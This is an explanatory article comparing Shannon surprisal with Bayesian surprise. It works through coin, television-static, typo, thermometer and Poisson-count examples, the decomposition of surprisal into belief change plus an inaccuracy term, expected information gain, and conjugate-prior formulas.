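# Bayesian Surprise and Shannon Information: How Much Should Data Change an Observer's Beliefs?

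## What do Shannon information and Bayesian surprise each measure?

Shannon information and Bayesian surprise both measure how much an observation matters to the person, animal or machine that makes it. Shannon information, also called surprisal, measures how improbable the observation was. Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moved the observer's beliefs about the world. Surprisal comes from the theory of communication that the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. The computer scientists Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti gave Bayesian surprise its name and usual formula in the early 2000s.

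Improbable events often change an observer's beliefs, so Shannon information and Bayesian surprise tend to rise together. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), a paper on autonomous systems, notes that they often behave similarly in practice. But they can also differ greatly. A frame of random static on a television has very high Shannon information, but a viewer who is used to static learns almost nothing from it, so its Bayesian surprise is close to zero.

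Both measures require an observer who holds probabilities. The simplest useful example is someone looking at a coin that may be biased.

### A coin that may have two heads

The coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the observer thinks the two equally likely. These two possibilities are the observer's *hypotheses*, the ways the world might be. Many papers call them "models", and θ stands for any one of them. The probabilities the observer assigns to the hypotheses before the toss form the *prior*, p(θ), which here is 1/2 for each hypothesis.

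A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, and a two-headed coin lands heads with probability 1. Each of these numbers is a *likelihood*, p(x|θ), the probability of the observation x if hypothesis θ is true. Likelihoods do not have to add up to 1 across the hypotheses (for heads they add up to 1.5), because they are probabilities of the observation, not degrees of belief in the hypotheses.

The observer does not know which likelihood applies but can still make a forecast, by averaging the likelihoods with the prior probabilities as weights:

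p(x) = Σ p(x|θ) p(θ), summing over the hypotheses

For heads, this comes to 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, which leaves 1/4 for tails. This average is the *predictive probability*. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) call it the marginal probability in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, and statisticians often call it the evidence.

Then the coin lands, and Bayes' theorem gives the observer's new probabilities, the *posterior*:

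p(θ|x) = p(x|θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The observer's belief in a hypothesis rises if the hypothesis made the observation more probable than the observer's overall forecast did, and falls if it made the observation less probable. After heads, belief in the two-headed hypothesis rises to 1 × 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3, and belief in the fair one falls to 1/3. After tails, belief in the fair hypothesis rises to 1 and belief in the two-headed one falls to 0, because a two-headed coin cannot land tails.

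### Surprisal and the cost of a message

The surprisal of an observation is −log p(x), the negative logarithm of its predictive probability. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. For the coin, heads has a surprisal of −log₂(3/4) ≈ 0.415 bits and tails has −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The term "surprisal" came after the theory, and *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) credits it to the engineer Myron Tribus.

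The logarithm and the name "information" both come from the problem Shannon (1948) was trying to solve in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He wanted to reproduce at one point a message that someone had selected at another, over a telegraph, telephone or television link. The sender picked the message from a set of possible messages, and the designer did not know which one it would be, so the system had to be able to carry any of them. The message's meaning was, in Shannon's words, "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, concluded that a message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent in information.

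If all the messages are equally likely, the information in each one depends only on how many there are, and the logarithm of that number is a convenient measure of it. A relay has two stable positions, so adding one relay to a group doubles the number of states the group can take, which adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm. A teletype with 32 equally likely symbols therefore sends log₂ 32 = 5 bits per symbol.

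Usually the messages are not equally likely, and an engineer who knows their probabilities can give shorter codes to the more likely ones. Telegraph operators already sent a single dot for E, the most common letter in English, and longer sequences for Q and Z. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that ignored these probabilities would use two binary digits for every letter. Shannon instead assigned 0 to A, 10 to B, 110 to C and 111 to D. These codewords have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, which equal the letters' surprisals, and the average falls to 1.75 digits per letter.

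The match is exact because these probabilities are all powers of one half. For other sources, Shannon's method gives each message a codeword at least as long as its surprisal but less than one digit longer. So surprisal can be read as the number of binary digits needed to send a particular message when the code suits the source.

The average surprisal of a source, worked out before anyone has seen its output, is its *entropy*:

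H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), summing over the possible observations

The entropy is 1.75 bits for the four letters and 3/4 × 0.415 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.811 bits for the suspicious coin. Shannon showed that entropy limits how fast symbols can be sent. If a noiseless channel can carry C bits per second and the source has an entropy of H bits per symbol, a good enough code can send symbols at an average rate as close as one likes to C/H per second, but no code can exceed that rate. He also derived the entropy formula from three requirements for a measure of uncertainty, such as that it grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. But he called this derivation "in no way necessary for the present theory" and wrote that the real justification of his definitions lay in their implications.

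Shannon takes the probabilities of the source as known. His extreme case is a machine that computes the digits of π. It can produce only one sequence, so its entropy is zero, and it needs no channel because a second machine at the other end could compute the same digits. An engineer who already has a statistical description of the source can use Shannon's measure to work out how much channel capacity transmission requires. The measure does not account for whether the output might show the engineer that the description was wrong.

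### Bayesian surprise and the effect of data on an observer

In *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, Baldi (2002) argued that Shannon's probabilities have to belong to somebody. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, he identified that person as the engineer who designs the communication system and whose model stays fixed. Yet the same data can mean very different things to different people. Baldi's example was the genome of the AIDS virus, a string of about 10,000 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Researchers find it of great significance and a layman finds it dull, but at two bits a letter it takes about 20,000 bits to transmit to either.

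In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, a 2005 conference paper, Itti and Baldi started from the observer instead of the channel. They held that the fundamental effect of new data is to turn a prior into a posterior. Data that leave the two identical carry no surprise, and surprise increases with the difference between them. The observer could be a person, a computer or a single neuron, as long as it makes sense to describe it as holding probabilities over hypotheses. They stressed that the same data may carry different amounts of surprise for different observers, or for one observer at different times.

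To turn this into a number they needed a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and they chose *relative entropy*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

This is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping P and Q generally changes the result. (Shannon used the phrase "relative entropy" for something else, the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest entropy that its alphabet allows, which for his four letters is 7/8.)

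*Bayesian surprise* is the relative entropy of the posterior from the prior:

KL(posterior‖prior) = Σ p(θ|x) log [p(θ|x) / p(θ)], summing over the hypotheses

Baldi's paper of 2002 had the prior in front, which gives different numbers.

Itti and Baldi also proposed a unit of surprise, the "wow". A doubling of the observer's belief in a hypothesis counts as one wow. In general, the number of wows for a hypothesis is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its posterior to its prior probability. Bayesian surprise is the average of these values over all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the coin lands tails, belief in the fair coin doubles from 1/2 to 1, which is one wow. The two-headed hypothesis now has probability zero, so it has no weight in the average, and the Bayesian surprise of tails is 1 wow.

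After heads, belief in the two-headed coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a change of log₂(4/3) = +0.415 wows. Belief in the fair coin falls from 1/2 to 1/3, a change of log₂(2/3) = −0.585 wows. Weighting these changes by the posterior gives 2/3 × 0.415 − 1/3 × 0.585 = 0.082 wows. The gain and the loss largely cancel, and the total is small, as expected, since heads was the more likely result and shifted the observer's beliefs only slightly.

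| Outcome | Predictive probability | Posterior: fair | Posterior: two-headed | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.415 bits | 0.082 bits |
| Tails | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The surprisal of heads and the wows gained by the two-headed hypothesis are both 0.415. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of posterior to prior equals the likelihood divided by the predictive probability. Heads has a likelihood of 1 under the two-headed hypothesis, so the ratio is 1/p(x), and its logarithm is the surprisal.

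A wow is numerically equal to a bit because both use base-2 logarithms, and most later papers write "bits". The separate name is still a useful reminder that the two units measure different quantities. *Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010) presents Bayesian surprise as a complement to Shannon's measure, not a replacement. Bayesian surprise also doesn't capture everything that seems to matter in the genome example. Baldi conceded in 2002 that it misses part of what makes data relevant, because it measures the change in a researcher's beliefs but not whether those beliefs were about anything important.

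### The forecast and the beliefs behind it

Surprisal, like Bayesian surprise, depends on the observer. Somebody who knows that the coin is fair gets 1 bit of surprisal from heads, not 0.415, and somebody who knows that it has two heads gets none. As Barto and colleagues point out, surprisal always presupposes some context or model, even when nobody writes it down. It is therefore misleading to call surprisal objective and Bayesian surprise subjective. *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals*, a 2020 neuroscience paper, comes close to this when it describes Shannon's measure as "stimulus-bound".

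Surprisal depends on the probabilities of outcomes, whereas Bayesian surprise depends on how much the probabilities of hypotheses change. Suppose a second observer is certain that the coin is bent and lands heads three times in four. Her forecast is the same as the first observer's, 3/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so her surprisals are also the same, 0.415 bits and 2 bits. But she has only one hypothesis, and its probability is 1 both before and after the toss, so her Bayesian surprise is zero whatever the outcome. Tails would change only the first observer's beliefs, by settling which hypothesis is true.

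This pair of observers illustrates a general result. Modirshanechi and colleagues classify measures of surprise by how they depend on the observer's beliefs. Surprisal depends only on the predictive probability that those beliefs gave to what actually happened. Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changed the beliefs themselves, so it requires the whole distribution over hypotheses and can't be calculated from surprisal alone. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) makes the same distinction between information about the observation and information gain about the states of the world behind it.

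An observer can calculate the surprisal of tails without revising any beliefs, even before the coin lands. Bayesian surprise requires the posterior, so Barto and colleagues describe it as a result of learning and not its direct cause. The coin's entropy of 0.811 bits is an average over heads and tails, whereas the 0.082 bits of Bayesian surprise for heads is an average over the two hypotheses, fair and two-headed, with the outcome held fixed. Baldi described this difference when he wrote that Shannon's definition "fixes the model and varies the data" and that his own does the reverse.

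Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Modirshanechi and colleagues collected 18 mathematical definitions of surprise, and they call surprisal "Shannon surprise". *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, a 2019 brain-recording study, follows Itti and Baldi's usage but reports that other researchers reserve "surprise" for Shannon's measure and call the KL quantity "model updating". The most confusing case is probably Arbital's *Shift towards the hypothesis of least surprise*, an online guide to Bayes' rule, which uses "Bayesian surprise" to mean how little probability a single hypothesis gave to the evidence. In that sense, tails is as surprising as possible for the two-headed hypothesis and moderately surprising for the fair one, regardless of how much the observer's own beliefs change.

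## Why can noise carry so much information and change almost no beliefs?

Surprisal is the sum of Bayesian surprise, which measures how much the observer's beliefs change, and an *inaccuracy term*, which measures how improbable the observation remains under the hypotheses the observer believes after seeing it. When data are noise, almost all of their surprisal comes from the inaccuracy term.

### Deriving the two parts from Bayes' theorem

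Solving Bayes' theorem for the predictive probability gives

p(x) = p(x|θ) p(θ) / p(θ|x)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns the product and the quotient into a sum:

−log p(x) = log [p(θ|x) / p(θ)] − log p(x|θ)

This equation holds separately for every hypothesis that still has some probability after the observation. The two pieces on the right differ from one hypothesis to another, but they always add up to the same surprisal, because θ does not appear on the left. The last step is to average both sides over the hypotheses, with the posterior probabilities as weights. Averaging does nothing to the left side, which is a constant, so

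−log p(x) = Σ p(θ|x) log [p(θ|x) / p(θ)] + Σ p(θ|x) [−log p(x|θ)]

surprisal = Bayesian surprise + inaccuracy term

We can check this with the coin that may have two heads. After heads, the observer assigns probability 2/3 to the two-headed coin, under which heads has a surprisal of 0 bits, and 1/3 to the fair coin, under which it has a surprisal of 1 bit. The inaccuracy term is therefore 1/3 × 1 = 0.333 bits, and adding the Bayesian surprise of 0.082 bits gives the overall surprisal of 0.415 bits. After tails, only the fair coin remains possible, so the inaccuracy term and the Bayesian surprise are 1 bit each, and the overall surprisal is 2 bits.

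*The Cost of Information*, Vigly's linguistics dissertation, credits this decomposition to work by Levy in 2005. The decomposition appears in several fields, and nearly every one has a different name for the inaccuracy term. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) calls it "reconstruction information", and *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* calls it "uncertainty".

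Statisticians who compare models use the same equation with the signs reversed. In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence for the Normal-Gamma Distribution* (2016), the logarithm of a model's evidence equals its accuracy minus its complexity, and the complexity is the relative entropy of the posterior from the prior. Bayesian surprise therefore lowers a model's score. If two models fit the data equally well, the one whose parameters moved less from their prior values scores higher.

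### A screen of static

Suppose a viewer switches on a television with 640 × 480 = 307,200 pixels, each either black or white. The viewer gives a probability of 0.999 to an ordinary broadcast and 0.001 to static. Under static, each pixel is independently black or white with probability 1/2, so every possible frame has probability 2^(−307,200) and carries 307,200 bits of Shannon information.

The ordinary broadcast also needs a likelihood. As a crude model, suppose that each pixel in a broadcast has a 9 in 10 chance of matching the pixel to its left, which loosely reflects the large areas of one shade in real pictures. In a frame of static, only about half the pixels match. Under the broadcast hypothesis, a match carries 0.15 bits and a mismatch 3.32 bits, so the frame averages 1.74 bits per pixel, or about 534,000 bits in total. The frame is therefore about 2^226,000 times more probable under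 static than under a broadcast. This far outweighs the prior odds of 999 to 1 against static, so one frame leaves the viewer practically certain of static.

The first frame raises belief in static from 1/1000 to almost 1, so its Bayesian surprise is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The second frame can barely raise that belief further.

| Frame of static | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise | Inaccuracy term |
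|---|---|---|---|
| First | 307,210 bits | 9.97 bits | 307,200 bits |
| Second and later | 307,200 bits | almost 0 | 307,200 bits |

Doubling the number of pixels in each direction would raise the inaccuracy term to 1,228,800 bits but leave the Bayesian surprise of the first frame unchanged. A picture of any size could produce at most 9.97 bits of Bayesian surprise for this viewer, because a belief that starts at 1/1000 can grow at most a thousandfold.

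Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, call this example the "snow-screen paradox" and trace it to Itti and Baldi, who described random snow as "in the long term the most boring of all television programs". The words "in the long term" matter because surprisal and Bayesian surprise are both high when the static begins, since it probably means that something has broken. The two measures separate only as the static continues. Surprisal stays high because the pixels remain unpredictable, but Bayesian surprise falls because the viewer already knows what kind of signal is arriving.

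Zarcone and colleagues explain the boredom partly by relevance: the individual pixels do not matter to anyone. That is true of most viewers, but the formula for Bayesian surprise has no term for relevance. The later frames score near zero because the viewer's hypotheses concern the type of signal, and no arrangement of random pixels bears on that any longer. (A viewer with hypotheses about every pixel would get a different answer.)

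Itti and Baldi reported similar behavior in the simple visual detectors they simulated for their 2005 paper. A shower of randomly colored pixels kept exciting all the detectors but soon stopped being surprising. A light that blinked steadily against a still background also soon stopped being surprising, but for a different reason. An observer can learn the rhythm of a regular blink and predict it, so its surprisal can fall along with its Bayesian surprise, whereas the surprisal of the random pixels never falls.

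Bayesian surprise can be near zero either because an observation was noise or because the observer was already confident in her beliefs. As data accumulate, each new observation moves the posterior less. *Mutual Information Surprise* raises this as a limitation of the measure, because an observer who has become "stubborn" in this way can overlook a rare anomaly that deserves attention.

### Twenty tosses of a coin

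Static is as likely to produce an entirely black frame as any other frame, yet a viewer who saw one would probably stop believing it was static. Coin tosses show the same effect with numbers small enough to work out in full. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 1/1000 to a coin having two heads and 999/1000 to its being fair, and then sees 20 tosses.

A particular sequence of 20 flips containing both heads and tails has a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million, under the fair coin and zero under the two-headed coin, which can't produce tails. The predictive probability is therefore 0.999 × 2^(−20), so the surprisal is just over 20 bits. Belief in the fair coin rises from 0.999 to 1, which is a Bayesian surprise of log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0014 bits.

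A sequence of 20 heads has the same probability of 2^(−20) under the fair coin, but a probability of 1 under the two-headed coin. Its predictive probability is therefore 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 2^(−20), or about 0.001001. Belief in the two-headed coin rises from 0.001 to 0.99905.

| Sequence | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise | Inaccuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular scrambled sequence | 20.0014 bits | 0.0014 bits | 20 bits |
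| 20 heads | 9.964 bits | 9.945 bits | 0.019 bits |

For this observer, 20 heads is about 1,050 times more probable than the scrambled sequence, because it can happen in two ways. Anyone who used surprisal to decide which result to investigate would therefore pick the wrong one. The Bayesian surprise of 20 heads is nearly 7,000 times that of the scrambled sequence.

For somebody completely sure that the coin is fair, both sequences have a surprisal of 20 bits and a Bayesian surprise of zero. Maguire, Moser and colleagues argue in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (2018) that people are almost never that certain outside games of chance. They cite the Bulgarian national lottery, which drew the same six numbers twice in a row in 2009. If the draws were fair, those numbers were as likely as any others the second time. Officials insisted that it was a coincidence, but a government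 minister set up a commission to investigate. He evidently assigned some prior probability to a rigged or faulty draw.

Maguire and colleagues also describe a way to tell the two kinds of sequence apart without listing hypotheses. Any sequence of 20 fair tosses takes 20 bits to encode toss by toss. A short computer program can print 20 heads, but a typical scrambled sequence has no description much shorter than itself. They measure surprise as the fraction of the toss-by-toss code that the shorter description saves. They report that this measure and the Bayesian one converge in the limit. For a string as short as 20 tosses, however, the program's length depends considerably on the programming language.

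Shorter runs of heads fall in between. After five heads, the observer's belief in a two-headed coin has risen only to about 3%, and after ten it is just over 50%. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's account of coincidence, which Zarcone and colleagues mention, fits the five-head case well. It defines a coincidence as an event that is more likely under some alternative explanation than under the accepted one, when the alternative still has too little support to replace it. If the coincidences continue, they become evidence for the alternative.

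### Observations that are improbable under every hypothesis

Itti and Baldi gave a simpler example, in which a piece of data is extremely improbable under both of two hypotheses. An outlier detector would raise an alarm, but the data do not help an observer decide between the hypotheses. Itti and Baldi call such an alarm a false positive.

Suppose two hypotheses each have a prior of 1/2, and each gives the observation a probability of one in a million. The predictive probability is then also one in a million, so the surprisal is 19.9 bits. The posterior for each hypothesis is still 1/2, so the Bayesian surprise is zero.

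If instead the likelihoods are one and three in a million, the posterior becomes 1/4 and 3/4, the surprisal is 18.9 bits, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.19 bits. Likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.3 would give the same posterior and Bayesian surprise, but a surprisal of only 2.3 bits. Multiplying every likelihood by the same factor multiplies the predictive probability by that factor, which cancels in Bayes' theorem, so only the ratios between likelihoods affect belief. Improbability shared by all the hypotheses increases only the inaccuracy term.

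Random detail is equally improbable under each hypothesis. Suppose the television viewer is already sure the screen is showing static and wonders whether the aerial has come loose or the station has gone off the air. If both faults produce the same static, each frame has a probability of 2^(−307,200) under either explanation. Each frame then carries 307,200 bits of information, but no number of frames will change how likely the viewer thinks each fault is.

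A misspelled word is a less extreme case, because it can be partly informative and partly noise. Vigly imagines a reader who sees "I want to visit England because I love the quaint English" followed by "langauge". Before seeing that last word, the reader gives a probability of 3/4 to "countryside" as the intended word and 1/4 to "language". Somebody who means "language" produces this particular misspelling with probability 1/8, and somebody who means "countryside" never does. The predictive probability of the misspelling is therefore 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, for a surprisal of 5 bits. Belief in "language" rises from 1/4 to 1, which accounts for 2 bits. The other 3 bits come from how rarely a writer who means "language" misspells it this way, and they don't change what the reader takes the sentence to mean.

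Vigly, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *When unpredictable does not mean difficult to process*, tested whether readers behave this way. They timed people reading sentences one word at a time, where a target word was either expected or unexpected and either spelled correctly or misspelled. The 21 language models they used assigned high surprisal to the typos whether or not the underlying word was expected. Readers slowed down relatively little for a typo in an expected word, and much more for one in an unexpected word. Their reading times followed the size of the change in belief better than they followed surprisal. The researchers designed the sentences by hand to make the two measures differ, so the experiment is good evidence that the measures can differ in human readers, but not that they often do in ordinary text.

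### Why a large change of belief requires an improbable observation

Noise has high surprisal and low Bayesian surprise. The reverse cannot happen when the data are discrete, meaning that the possible observations form a list, as tosses, words and black-and-white frames do. A probability is never more than 1, so −log p(x|θ) is never negative. The inaccuracy term is an average of such numbers, so it is never negative either. Subtracting it from surprisal can only lower the total:

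Bayesian surprise ≤ surprisal

An observation can yield 10 bits of Bayesian surprise only if the observer had given it a probability of 1/1,024 or less. A large change of belief therefore requires an improbable observation, but an improbable observation, such as a particular pattern of static, can leave beliefs almost unchanged.

The two measures are equal only when the inaccuracy term is zero, which happens when every hypothesis that the observation doesn't rule out had assigned it probability 1. In Vigly's example, both measures would be 2 bits if everyone who meant "language" typed "langauge". For twenty heads, the measures are nearly equal because the two-headed coin hypothesis assigns heads probability 1 and ends up with nearly all the posterior probability.

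The two measures need not rise and fall together, despite the inequality. Zhou and colleagues, who study readers' beliefs about a sentence's grammatical structure, compare "The dog chased the cat" with "The dog chased the table". The last words have very different surprisals, but both complete the same structure, so a reader's beliefs about structure should change by similar amounts. Most of the difference in surprisal is in the inaccuracy term.

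The inequality can fail for continuous measurements because they have probability densities instead of probabilities, and a density can exceed 1. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 1 meter, with equal priors, and an instrument measures it with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 centimeter. A reading of exactly 0 settles which value is correct, so the Bayesian surprise is 1 bit. The predictive density at that reading is about 20 per meter, and treating it as a probability gives a "surprisal" of −4.3 bits. Switching to centimeters changes this to +2.3 bits but leaves the Bayesian surprise at 1 bit. Real instruments round their readings to discrete values, which have probabilities, so the inequality holds for them.

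### How much an observation can be expected to teach

An experimenter has to decide what to observe before knowing the result, so the useful quantity is the *expected information gain*, the average of Bayesian surprise over the possible observations. We write X for the observation before it is made and Θ for the unknown true hypothesis. Averaging each term of the decomposition, with the predictive probabilities p(x) as weights, gives a formula for the expected information gain.

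The average surprisal is the entropy of the data, H(X). The average of the inaccuracy term is

Σ p(x) Σ p(θ|x) [−log p(x|θ)], summing over observations and hypotheses

By Bayes' theorem p(x) p(θ|x) equals p(θ) p(x|θ), so the same sum is

Σ p(θ) Σ p(x|θ) [−log p(x|θ)]

The inner sum is the entropy that the data would have if θ were true, and the outer sum averages this over the prior. Statisticians call the result the conditional entropy, H(X|Θ). Subtracting it from the entropy of the data leaves

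expected information gain = H(X) − H(X|Θ)

This difference is also called the mutual information between the data and the hypotheses. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes it as the expected reduction in predictive uncertainty from observing θ. It measures how much better the observer could forecast the data after learning which hypothesis is true.

For one toss of the coin with equal priors, H(X) is 0.811 bits. Somebody who knew which coin it was would face 1 bit of uncertainty half the time and none the other half, so H(X|Θ) is 0.5 bits. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.311 bits. Averaging the Bayesian surprises gives the same answer, 3/4 × 0.082 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.311.

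For pure noise, knowing the true hypothesis does not improve the forecast. With the loose aerial and the silent station, H(X) and H(X|Θ) are both 307,200 bits per frame, so the expected information gain is zero.

The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced this quantity in 1956 in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, almost half a century before Bayesian surprise was named. He built on Shannon's work but put a prior over the hypotheses, and he was interested in experiments whose purpose was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". He defined the gain as the expected fall in the entropy of the observer's beliefs, H(Θ) − H(Θ|X). *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) derives that this equals the average of log p(x|θ) − log p(x), which is H(X) − H(X|Θ).

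Bayesian surprise and the fall in entropy agree on average, but they can disagree about a single result. Suppose the coin with a 1/1000 chance of having two heads lands heads ten times in a row. The observer goes from near certainty that the coin is fair to roughly even odds, so the entropy of her beliefs rises by 0.99 bits, which counts as a loss of information by that measure. The Bayesian surprise is 4.05 bits, because she has learned a good deal even though she is now less sure of the answer.

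Lindley proposed his measure for comparing experiments and did not derive it from decision theory. According to *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026), Bernardo connected the two in 1979. He considered a scientist who must report a probability distribution and is scored on it. The score should make honest reporting the best policy and depend only on the probability that the report gave to the truth. Under mild conditions, only a logarithmic score does both, and the expected improvement in that score from running an experiment is Lindley's expected information gain.

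When every available measurement is equally noisy, an experimenter can safely choose the one that is hardest to predict. H(X|Θ) is then the same for all of them, so the measurement with the highest entropy also has the highest expected information gain. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, calls this strategy "maximum entropy sampling". It fails when some options are much noisier than others, because an agent that seeks out unpredictable data may then end up watching static.

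Expected information gain can look paradoxical, because a coherent observer can never expect her beliefs to move in a particular direction. The average of the posterior over possible observations is always the prior:

Σ p(x) p(θ|x) = p(θ), summing over the possible observations

With equal priors on the two coins, an observer's belief in the two-headed coin rises to 2/3 with probability 3/4 and falls to 0 with probability 1/4. Her average belief after the toss is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, the same as before it. If she expected the toss to raise her confidence on average, she would already have reason to be more confident.

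But the *size* of the change is positive in both cases, 0.082 bits for heads and 1 bit for tails, so the sizes cannot cancel the way rises and falls do. An experiment is more informative when its possible posteriors scatter more widely around the prior. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) generalizes this point. It sets minimal requirements for a measure of the information in an experiment and shows that every measure meeting them amounts to a measure of how much the likelihood ratios vary across possible results. For pure noise, the likelihood ratios are always 1, so every possible posterior equals the prior.

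## How is Bayesian surprise computed?

Computing Bayesian surprise means choosing the hypotheses and a prior, updating the prior with the data, and taking the relative entropy between the posterior and the prior. With two possible coins, this took a line of arithmetic. In a series of observations, each posterior becomes the prior for the next. But many hypotheses concern a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a coin's exact bias. The sum over hypotheses then becomes an integral, and most such integrals have no exact formula.

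Bayesian surprise has a formula in some standard cases where the prior is *conjugate*, meaning that the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior. Two numbers are then enough to describe the observer's beliefs, and each observation changes them by simple arithmetic. Baldi derived several such formulas in 2002, with the prior first. The formulas below put the posterior first. They use natural logarithms, so they give surprise in *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

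### A coin of unknown bias

Let θ be the probability that a coin lands heads. The conjugate prior is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1). Setting a = b = 1 makes it uniform. A head adds 1 to a and a tail adds 1 to b, so a and b are running counts that each start at 1. The predictive probability of heads is a/(a+b).

After a head, the ratio of posterior to prior is θ divided by a/(a+b). Averaging its logarithm under the posterior gives

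Bayesian surprise of a head = ln[(a+b)/a] − [ψ(a+b+1) − ψ(a+1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which most statistical software includes. When a and b are whole numbers, the second bracket equals the sum 1/(a+1) + 1/(a+2) + … + 1/(a+b).

For an observer with a uniform prior, the first head gives a Bayesian surprise of ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193 nats, or 0.279 bits. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the beta parameters a and b are both 51, and another head gives only 0.007 bits. The surprisal is 1 bit in both cases because the observer gave heads a probability of 1/2.

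| Tosses already seen (N), half of them heads | Surprisal of another head | Bayesian surprise in bits | Bayesian surprise in nats | 1/(2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.279 | 0.193 | – |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.0070 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.00072 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 |

The surprise soon settles at about 1/(2N) nats. If the coin is biased, the rarer side gives more than this and the more common side gives less, but the average is the same. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a tail gives about 4.5/N nats and a head about 0.056/N, which average to 0.5/N when weighted by their probabilities.

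Surprise falls at this rate because of how the belief narrows. After N tosses, the standard deviation of the belief is proportional to 1/√N, while one more toss moves its mean by an amount proportional to 1/N. The mean therefore moves by about 1/√N of a standard deviation, and relative entropy grows with the square of that shift, which gives the 1/N rate. Baldi derived this rate for binary data and for the mean of Gaussian data, and Baldi and Itti later stated it for sequential Bayesian learning in general. The rate requires hypotheses that form a continuum. With a short list of distinct hypotheses, surprise can fall much faster, as it did for the television viewer after one frame of static.

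Putting the prior before the posterior in the KL divergence, as Baldi did, raises the surprise of the first head from 0.279 to 0.443 bits. After 100 tosses, the two orders differ by only about 1% for the next head. But if the observer takes in 50 heads and 50 tails as one batch, the surprise is 2.3 bits with the posterior first and 41 bits with the prior first. The uniform prior gives weight to strongly biased coins, which the batch has practically ruled out, and those coins dominate the average when it is weighted by the prior.

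### A measurement with known noise

Suppose somebody wants to know the temperature of a room and has a thermometer with normally distributed errors of known variance. Her prior is a normal distribution with mean μ. How far she should trust a reading x depends on the ratio

K = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

Engineers call K the Kalman gain. The reading moves the mean of her belief from μ to μ + K(x−μ) and multiplies its variance by 1−K. The relative entropy between the two normal distributions is

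Bayesian surprise = ½[−ln(1−K) − K + K²(x−μ)²/prior variance]

The terms without x come from the belief narrowing, and the last term comes from its mean shifting. Even a reading equal to μ has some Bayesian surprise, 0.097 nats when K = 1/2, because it makes the observer more certain.

Say she expects 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the thermometer's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 °C. Her forecast for the reading combines both uncertainties, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41 °C. A reading three of these standard deviations above her forecast is 24.2 °C. With K = 1/2, that reading moves her estimate to 22.1 °C and gives 2.35 nats of Bayesian surprise.

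Now suppose she has already averaged 100 readings, so her belief has a standard deviation of only 0.1 °C. The predictive standard deviation is almost entirely due to the thermometer, and a reading three predictive standard deviations above her estimate is 23.0 °C. K is now 1/101, so the estimate moves to 20.03 °C, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.045 nats.

In both cases, the outlier has 4.5 nats more surprisal than a reading equal to the forecast. A fraction K of this excess goes into Bayesian surprise and the rest goes into the inaccuracy term. K is in effect the share of the discrepancy that the observer attributes to her own ignorance rather than to thermometer error.

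This calculation assumes she knows how noisy the thermometer is. If she doesn't, an outlier can also change her belief about the noise. Baldi gives formulas for that case too, and finds that surprise is greatest when the data are much more or much less spread out than the observer expected.

### Counting events, and why an observer may need to forget

The third standard case is a count of events that occur independently at an unknown average rate, such as the spikes of a neuron. Given the rate, the count in each interval follows a Poisson distribution. The conjugate prior for the rate is the gamma distribution, with parameters α and β and mean α/β. A count of x events in one interval changes these to

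α + x and β + 1

so α keeps a tally of events and β a tally of intervals. The surprise is

Bayesian surprise = x ψ(α+x) − ln[Γ(α+x)/Γ(α)] + α ln[(β+1)/β] − (α+x)/(β+1)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Itti and Baldi used Poisson rates as the hypotheses of a visual neuron, the basis of their model of where people look in videos.

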